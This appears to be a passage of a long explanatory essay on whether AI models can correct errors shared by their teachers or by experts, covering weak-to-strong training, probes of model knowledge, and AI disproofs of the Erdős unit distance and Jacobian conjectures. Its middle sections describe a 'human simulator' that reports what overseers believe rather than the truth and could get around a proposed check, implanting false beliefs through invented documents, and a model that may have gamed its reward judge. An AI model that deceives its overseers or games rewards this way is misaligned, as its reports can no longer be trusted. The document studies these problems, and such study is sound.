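student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

The *misfit* is the average difference between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. The remainder ε is small under favourable conditions. If ε is zero, the student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit. This seems backwards, since training is meant to make the student match the teacher.

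In a simple example, an appraiser's estimates add 10 kilograms to the true weight of every ox. He also adds 20 kilograms for oxen from a dealer he favours and subtracts 20 for oxen from her rival, who sells the same number of oxen in the same sizes. His errors are therefore +30 kilograms for the first dealer and −10 for the second, and his average squared error is 500. A student learns from thousands of his estimates, and we assume that an ox's girth determines its true weight.

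| What the student knows about each ox | Teacher's squared error | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girth only | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Girth and dealer | 500 | 0 | 500 |

A student that knows only the girth cannot reproduce the favouritism. Its best fit is halfway between the two dealers, which is 10 kilograms too high for every ox. If it also knows the dealer, it can fit every estimate exactly, and it then makes the same errors as its teacher. The favouritism is just as systematic as the 10 kilograms, but whether the student inherits it depends on whether the student can represent it.

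Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a broad class of simple learners that face several teachers at once. They compare two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5. The only thing that changes the student's error is whether the student can represent the teachers' largest error, which raises it from 3 to 6. The most accurate teacher therefore isn't always the best one, because a teacher with a big error that the student filters out can be more useful than one with a small error that the student learns.

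Misfit isn't good in itself. A student that ignored its labels and guessed would have a large misfit, but also a large ε. Xu and colleagues show that ε vanishes when the student's answers equal the average answer of all the teachers that could have led to that student. An error that all those teachers make remains, just as averaging many appraisers doesn't remove an error they share.

A teacher's omissions can be as harmful as its mistakes. If the appraiser ignores an animal's age, his estimates won't vary with age, and the student learns to ignore it too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes such blind spots as a limit on the student's performance, because matching the teacher means discarding something the student could have learned.

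The theory also suggests that more training on a flawed teacher's labels can do harm. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied small image-recognition networks with plenty of data. The student corrected nearly all of its teacher's errors early in training, but when training continued until it fitted every label, its error rate returned almost to the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that too many labels can have the same effect because the student picks up the teacher's noise, although with too few it learns too little. The paper cites a large 2025 study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

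Pretraining therefore helps most when it has given the student a simple representation of the right answer and no equally simple representation of the teacher's mistake. Errors caused by a small model's limited capacity often meet this condition, but popular human misconceptions often don't, because a model trained on human writing can represent almost any common belief.

### Birds and backgrounds

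A teacher that relies on a misleading clue more closely resembles human experts who share an error. Photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. It then does well on typical photographs but badly on one of a duck standing in a wood. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether a stronger student trained by such a teacher can avoid the same mistake.

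In their mathematical model, whether the student beats the teacher depends on how common atypical pictures are in the data that trained the teacher and in the pictures the teacher labels for the student. If the two proportions are equal, the student beats the teacher, provided it gets enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. For instance, if atypical pictures make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the student's, the student may fail to beat the teacher however many labels it gets. The model assumes that the teacher and the student could both learn the right answer from good data.

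Experiments with five pretrained vision models and four sets of photographs broadly agreed. When teachers had learned from the original, lopsided data, in which at most 5% of pictures were atypical, their students did better than they did. But the advantage became smaller when the students learned from a more balanced mix of pictures, which is surprising because balanced data is the usual cure for such a bias. A likely reason is that the teacher mislabels the atypical pictures, so a balanced collection contains more of its errors, all biased in the same direction. Collecting unusual cases may not help much if the same biased experts label them.

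Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the pictures it was most confident about, using a training rule that penalises disagreement with the teacher less. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a set of faces to 11.7% on a set of everyday objects. But where the teacher was biased and the student's pictures were balanced, the method worked partly by dropping many of the atypical pictures. This reduced the student's exposure to the teacher's errors but didn't correct the labels.

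### Learning when to trust the teacher

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also leave out unreliable labels, but they find them by training a small network on the teacher's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its answer. The network estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the student learns only from the answers with the highest estimates.

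In one test, the teacher was a small language model that got 43.1% of multiple-choice questions right. A student thirteen times its size scored 73.8% without extra training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers, and 80.9% after training on the trusted answers. That was close to the 81.2% it scored after training on correct answers. In several other tests, training on the trusted answers led to slightly higher scores than training on correct ones.

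So a teacher that is usually wrong can still be useful if we can tell when it is right. But the small network needs questions with known answers to learn this. These can come from a different set of questions, and this test used a large collection of exam questions. The network's judgment carried over to other multiple-choice tests, but got worse on different types of tasks, such as chess puzzles.

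This limits what the method can do about a shared error. If the answer key contains the error, the network will learn to treat the teacher's label as correct when the teacher makes that error. If a teacher is wrong about every case of some kind, there are no good labels for those cases to select. The student would have to work them out from what it learned elsewhere.

### Answers that people believe

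A model trained on human text may repeat people's misconceptions even if it has also learned the truth. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *MechELK* (2026) describes the test as 817 questions in 38 categories on which models trained on human text tend to give false answers. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful because they were better at imitating human text, including its misconceptions.

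Today's leading models rarely fall for such questions, but this isn't evidence that they can correct an error experts share. Specialists had already refuted these misconceptions in writing, so a model could learn the right answers from their work. The questions and answers have also been online for five years, so models may have seen them in training.

The problem is harder when nobody can supply the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks normal while a thief steals a diamond. The model may well contain the information that the diamond will be gone, since it has to predict the effects of the tampering. The difficulty is getting the model to report it.

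They could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what is really happening, on cases that people understand well. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* reports what the model itself has worked out. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

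If the training answers contain even one mistake that the questioner believes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even error-free answers give a model no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true. For example, suppose a model can tell from a photograph that an ox weighs 500 kilograms, but appraisers with the faulty table mark its answers. The direct translator loses marks each time it gives a true weight like this one, while the human simulator says 510 and gets full marks.

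The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, offered prizes for ways to rule out the human simulator. One proposal was to reward a reporter whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. According to its *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful. Preferring the simpler or faster reporter doesn't help either if imitating a person is simpler and faster than translating the model's knowledge. These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does.

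### Reading the truth from inside

When a model's answers can't be trusted, its activations may still indicate whether a statement is true. Researchers train a *probe*, usually a very simple classifier, to predict this from the activations.

The weak-to-strong experiments gave some reason for hope. On a selection of the text tasks, probes trained with correct answers were right 72% of the time before the model had any fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, such probes were right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made correct answers easier to recover from inside the model, although the model still repeated some of the teacher's errors.

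Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied this gap by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, the models judged whether a given sum was correct, and for Bob they learned to accept a result only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in reliability between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when Bob's questions were harder than any it had trained on.

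The probes worked best in the models' middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. This suggests that the models first computed the correct answer and then the one Bob would give.

But these models had learned the right answers from Alice, and the probes had learned from her too. When all experts share an error, there is no Alice to learn from. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a probe that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth must. Across six models, the probe beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. But a pattern that tracks what most experts believe passes the same test, since experts who believe that humans have 48 chromosomes also deny that they don't. In the experiments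 with Alice and Bob, this probe recovered 54% of the difference when it learned from Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when it learned from everyone's.

Later work has made probes look less dependable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models and found that common probes did not transfer reliably and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe may also learn to do the task itself, in which case its success isn't evidence of the model's knowledge. Researchers are also trying other methods, such as *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona within the model to reveal the model's knowledge.

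Even a perfect probe could only reveal what the model had worked out, and tests of probes seldom include questions it hasn't worked out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks whether probes can recover what a model normally believes while it is playing someone who believes the opposite. The researchers discarded every question that the model normally gets wrong. This is sensible for testing a lie detector, but it removes the questions on which the model sincerely shares a human error.

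### When the error is in the model too

Training on false answers can also change what a model represents. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a language model to play historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, who held beliefs we now know are false. They placed the model's internal representations on a scale from 0 (a typical false statement) to 1 (a typical true one).

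Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model play its part almost perfectly, but moved the old falsehoods up the scale by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model to describe itself in character, moved them by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The model was still closer to acting out most of the old beliefs than to holding them, but the more thorough training had begun to change how it represented them.

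Documents can implant a false belief more effectively than role-play. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the implanted beliefs can behave much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradict basic facts remain fragile. One model changed its beliefs even though, when asked, it rated many of the documents as highly artificial. Real textbooks that repeat an honest mistake would presumably be at least as convincing.

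A strong model cannot use its pretraining to correct a teacher's error if pretraining taught it the same error. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that probes probably detect a mixture of what is true and what people widely accept, because models learn mostly by imitating human text. Separating the two would require examples where the accepted belief is wrong and somebody knows it. Nobody can provide such examples for an error that all the experts still share.

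## Can reasoning alone overturn a belief that most experts hold?

A model that learns the experts' error from their writing may also learn facts that contradict it. Mathematics is a clean test of whether reasoning from such facts is enough, because a proof needs no new observations. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 and that most specialists believed.

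### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid has more pairs of points one unit apart. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row and column, and from those three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√1105, most have 32 partners, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four different ways.

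But the finer the spacing, the more points the grid needs before most of them have all their partners inside it. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős reached

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, an exponent such as 1.01 is out of reach once n is large enough. The best limit that anyone had proved was far higher. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter showed that the number of pairs cannot exceed a constant times n^(4/3).

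OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The model's proof did not give a value for δ. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, then reached an exponent of 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He puts the gain at roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. If Erdős had been right, that gain would have shrunk towards zero as the number of points grew.

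Drawing examples would not have exposed the error. By a rough calculation, Sawin's formula overtakes Erdős's only when n has more than a billion billion digits.

### Changing the number system instead of the grid

To see how the counterexample generalises Erdős's grid, we have to treat the grid's points as numbers. We write the point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers the *Gaussian integers*. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. An arrangement with many unit distances therefore needs many numbers of absolute value 1 that share a small denominator.

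Such numbers come from primes that split into two factors. In the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5. Using more primes that split, such as 13 and 17, multiplies how many of these numbers are available. Erdős in effect kept the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes. But each new prime also enlarges the denominator, so the grid needs many more points.

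The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The Gaussian integers belong to a *number field* of degree 2, which means that it takes two ordinary coordinates to specify a number in it. Other number fields have much higher degrees. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair offers a choice. The supply of numbers with absolute value 1 then grows exponentially with f, while the denominator stays the same. (Not every combination of factors yields an actual number in the field, but a counting argument shows that enough of them do.)

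The relevant numbers form a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and projects them onto a plane, where they become the required arrangement. In the simplified proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, if we count each pair once in each direction. B is larger than A, and neither depends on f. So

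log(pairs) / log(points) ≥ log B / log A > 1

If A were 100 and B were 110, for instance, the exponent would be at least 1.02 however large f became.

The hard part is keeping A and B fixed. In most sequences of number fields, the lattice gets sparser as the degree rises, and the gain disappears. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to construct infinite towers of fields that avoid this. The simplified proof uses such a tower and gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

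### How firmly did specialists believe it?

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof, and nine of them wrote the simplified version, along with signed remarks. Noga Alon and colleagues say perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. Alon, who heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, calls this the common belief and thinks everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, writes that Erdős consistently believed his upper bound, although Erdős offered his prize, eventually $500, for a proof or a disproof.

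Nobody surveyed the field before the disproof, and the nine gave their recollections only afterward. Several of them had done little or no work on the problem. But Erdős had published his opinion decades earlier, and the people who knew the problem best agree about what their colleagues thought.

Experts had decent reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had improved on Erdős's construction for eighty years. Mathematicians had also proved that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, in a certain sense of "most".

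Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, describes another reason that misled him. If the unit distance conjecture is true, no single distance can occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times among n points. Since n points have about n²/2 pairs, they must then determine at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved in work published in 2015 that they do, and Gowers took this as a sign that the conjecture was true too. But a false conjecture can have true consequences, and a set of points can have one very common distance and still have many rare ones.

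The belief was not unanimous. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample after a colleague, Boris Alexeev, suggested using number fields. He tried families of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also considered letting the degree grow, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress.

### Why nobody found it

Bloom thinks a human discoverer would have had to meet four conditions. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, make a real attempt to disprove the conjecture, see promise in moving Erdős's construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems supply the right fields. If one in ten of the people who worked seriously on the problem met each of the other three conditions, and the conditions were independent, only one in a thousand would have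 met them all. The true share was probably smaller, since people who study points in the plane seldom specialise in class field theory.

Sawin explains that the natural way to use other number fields is to choose one and take ever larger pieces of its lattice. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound, whichever field one chooses. Even a mathematician who tried other fields would therefore reasonably have concluded that the choice of field doesn't matter. But the gain comes only from changing the field at every step.

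Gowers tries to measure how much harder the shared belief made the proof to find. His research group rates a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible series. For this proof, his opening hint is "Look for a counterexample". Gowers argues that this hint was worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. For instance, an expert who gives the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false learns log₂ 32 = 5 bits on hearing that it is false. In Gowers's formula, 5 bits multiply the search by 32, compared with 2 for a single bit.

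Gowers's later hints are to generalise the best known construction, and then to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. He suspects that the whole series of hints is fairly short, and much shorter than the one an expert would need for the Guth–Katz theorem.

Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, suggests that researchers on problems like this may have anchored on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or that the solution may have needed ideas from a field most of them didn't know. He finds both explanations uncomfortable because they suggest that specialisation has caused mathematicians to miss some good results. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. However, nobody had a reason to assemble them before the model produced its proof.

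Wood's claim is hard to test, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. An experiment with a weaker model gives the claim some support. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes a transcript in which the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 reached the same result. The user told it that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Gowers's opening hint provided much of what the weaker model needed.

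### What OpenAI asked the model

The available accounts indicate that OpenAI did not tell its model to look for a counterexample. Such an instruction would have supplied the step that specialists found hardest. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the team asked whether Erdős was right. A reader's comment on *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane* *and AI* (2026), a post on computer scientist Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, adds that the published prompt, itself written by an AI, asks for a proof or a disproof. Other readers suspected that OpenAI had tried many prompts before this one worked, but offered no evidence. OpenAI says that it ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not tailor it to this one.

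The model had surely read that mathematicians expected the conjecture to hold. Yet Arul Shankar, who read the edited record of its reasoning that OpenAI gave the nine, says most of it concerns ways to build a counterexample. In one passage the model observed that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance. Shankar attributes the success to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a bias towards constructions. That bias would have wasted effort if the conjecture had been true, so we cannot tell from one success whether the model judged the odds better than the experts did or gave them less weight.

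Persistence mattered. A model can cheaply pursue many unpromising ideas, whereas a mathematician can lose a year to a hopeless search for a counterexample. Litt points out that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, most of which they fail to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an agent from Google DeepMind resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each.

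Experts' pessimism about a problem can also carry over to models. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs who solved several Erdős problems with AI, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was open. They learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Decades of text describe how hard well-known open problems are, and this seems to have led GPT-5.2 to give up.

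### A counterexample that many specialists half expected

Two months later, another AI result refuted the famous Jacobian conjecture, but this time specialists had been divided. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials, which involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small enough region around any point. Ott-Heinrich Keller put the conjecture in its general form in 1939. It says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

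On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A computer algebra system quickly confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Anyone can check by hand that the map cannot be reversed, because it sends different points to the same place. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second coordinate is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

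The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. For the determinant of such a map to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to be zero, far more than the number of coefficients one is free to choose, so Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find it. He traces the example to the multiplication of polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic is therefore three-to-one, even though one can still tell which factor is which when the product changes slightly. With suitable restrictions, this multiplication becomes the map that Alpöge posted.

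Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) defines a conjecture as something mathematicians believe to be true but have not settled. That definition fits the unit distance conjecture better than the Jacobian conjecture. Harvard's course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book as saying that mathematicians widely believed the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions but suspected it was false in higher ones. Specialists had had grounds for this suspicion since the 1990s, because the closely related Markus–Yamabe conjecture had already failed in every dimension above two, as van den Essen describes in *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*.

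The counterexample therefore confirmed a suspicion and did not overturn a consensus. The two-dimensional case, which most specialists did believe, is still open. The result is good evidence that a model can find something experts could not, but it does little to show that a model can recognize an error they share.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, is another example that needs care. It concerns *polytopes*, the counterparts of shapes such as the cube in any number of dimensions. According to the conjecture, you can get from any corner of a polytope to any other by following a number of edges that is at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces.

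Earlier evidence had been mixed. Francisco Santos had refuted Warren Hirsch's original, stricter conjecture in 2010 with a 43-dimensional polytope, but Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved in 1992 that the shortest path can never be much longer than a polynomial would allow. This history doesn't show that specialists shared a belief in the polynomial version, so disproving it shouldn't count as overturning a consensus either.

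### What reasoning could correct

The unit distance conjecture is the clearest of the three cases, and the experts' error there was an inference gap. The theorems about towers of number fields had been in print for decades, and number theorists had used similar towers to construct codes and pack spheres, so the experts erred mainly in where they searched. Gasarch writes on the blog Computational Complexity that the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find.

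This is why the argument about the ox does not apply. The appraisers' estimates fitted two different weights equally well, so reasoning could not choose between them. The mathematicians' opinions also fitted either answer, but their theorems implied that the conjecture was false. A model could have discovered this by reasoning from the theorems, whereas merely reproducing the opinions would have led it to call the conjecture probably true.

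Several of the nine were less impressed by the model's disproof of the conjecture than they would have been by a proof. Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved it, then was relieved to learn of his mistake the next morning. He thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things. This is a fair point about mathematical depth, but if experts wrongly believe that no arrangement of a certain kind exists, finding one corrects them.

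Correcting one belief can undermine others. Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. But when Sawin examined whether the method could improve the known results on distinct distances, or on unit distances in three dimensions, he found serious obstacles to both.

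### A proof needs no vote

Someone who claims that most experts are wrong usually has to persuade those same experts. A proof can establish the claim without their agreement, because whether each step follows from the previous ones doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. Software such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many mathematicians believe the theorem.

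Logical Intelligence used *Aleph Prover*, its AI system for writing formal proofs, to formalize the unit distance disproof in Lean, a proof checker. The Jacobian counterexample was checked even faster. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says that Lean had verified it by the time he woke up the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it separately with another proof checker, Isabelle. Anthropic had not explained how the model found the counterexample, but people could check it without knowing that.

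Such checks matter more as AI produces more mathematics. Wood warns that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. Bloom complains about 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked and no human has read. A formal check can settle whether such a paper's argument is valid.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what they meant. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, the software may correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. It also doesn't check whether a result is new. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price took to be the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

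A valid proof also may not explain much. Akhil Mathew, whose question prompted the Jacobian result, told Roytburg that one can check the counterexample, but that he would like "to be able to tell a story" about it. Tao's post partly provided such a story within two days.

### Joining two medical literatures

Reasoning from published facts can suggest new conclusions in medicine too, but it cannot establish them in the same way. In the best-known example, from 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease. In this disease, cold sharply reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and that it affects how blood vessels react. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have abnormalities in these same respects. The two groups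 of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found none that proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

Like the model, which joined results from geometry and number theory, Swanson combined findings from fields whose specialists seldom read one another's work. His inference was weaker than a mathematical one, in which A implies C if A implies B and B implies C. Fish oil may make blood less viscous, and viscous blood may make Raynaud's worse, but fish oil may still not help patients. The change may be too small to matter, or the patients' thick blood may be an effect of the disease and not one of its causes. Swanson's reading gave researchers a good reason to run a trial, but it could not predict the result with certainty.

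Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a controlled trial in 1989. They gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil and tested how their hands responded to cold. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but did not help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

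## What does a model conclude if it has read only the writings of a mistaken era?

Swanson worked from papers that were each roughly right. A scientific revolution is a harder case, because people took a mistaken theory for granted in most of what they wrote before it. In the 1890s, for example, almost all physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, and they wrote this in their textbooks.

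Researchers can now rerun such cases by training a language model only on text from before the revolution, giving it the observations that the old theory could not explain, and seeing whether it rejects the theory. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. He would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

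### Why modern models can't take the test

Today's leading models are far more capable than any model trained only on old books, but they have also read about what came later. Telling them to ignore that knowledge doesn't work reliably. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect an earlier cutoff date.

Another option is to disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters saw two rival explanations of a finding and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the established theory. One pair set Einstein's relativity against an ether theory by the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but when arbitrary labels replaced them it was right only 48% of the time, close to the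 50% expected from guessing.

The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers rather than judging the explanations. That may be right, but there were only five pairs, and the model picked relativity every time, even when it was disguised. The model also did much worse without names on two pairs that the researchers had invented, so the names may have given it clues other than which theory won historically. Still, we can't take a modern model's answer to a famous controversy as evidence of good judgment.

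Five researchers have proposed a formal procedure called the Einstein Test. After the developers submit their system, a committee chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system may ask for the result of any experiment that was possible at the time, and it passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better. The researchers also warn against instructions that point to facts whose importance only became clear later.

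### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has tried a version of the experiment. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

Hla then trained the model further on physics texts from the period, and after that used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A modern language model judged the answers and set the reward. Hla's test prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and named the relevant classical assumptions.

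Supplying the observations was fair. Physicists learned only in 1902 that brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, so a model could not have read this in older books. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta. By describing the effect, Hla gave the model the facts it lacked but left it to infer the explanation.

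The model occasionally came close. According to 张, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. But it mostly failed, and its answers tended to imitate the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Before the reward training, the model favoured classical concepts over the ones that replaced them, and training it on more physics from the period apparently strengthened this preference. We would expect this from imitation training, because the people who wrote most about light in the 1890s believed in the ether.

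Hla doubts that even the occasional successes mean much. The model may have gamed the reward by learning what the judge scored highly. Hindsight may also have shaped the experiment, because the judge's knowledge of twentieth-century physics could influence its scores and steer the model towards ideas that nobody had in 1900. A judge that picks the best of 16 answers can pass on up to 4 bits of information, by the measure that Gowers applied to hints in mathematics, and reinforcement learning repeats such choices many times.

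Naming the classical assumptions is also a large hint, like telling a mathematician to look for a counterexample. Hindsight can even affect how people read the answers. Suppose a model makes 200 suggestions about light and one resembles quanta. A modern reader would spot it at once, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it to the other 199.

### How capable are these models?

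GPT-1900 failed despite all this help, so we can be fairly confident it could not have found the new physics alone. But the failure may reflect the model's weakness more than the limits of what anyone could infer from old books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

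| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. It struggled with school science, so it was unlikely to discover relativity whatever texts it was trained on.

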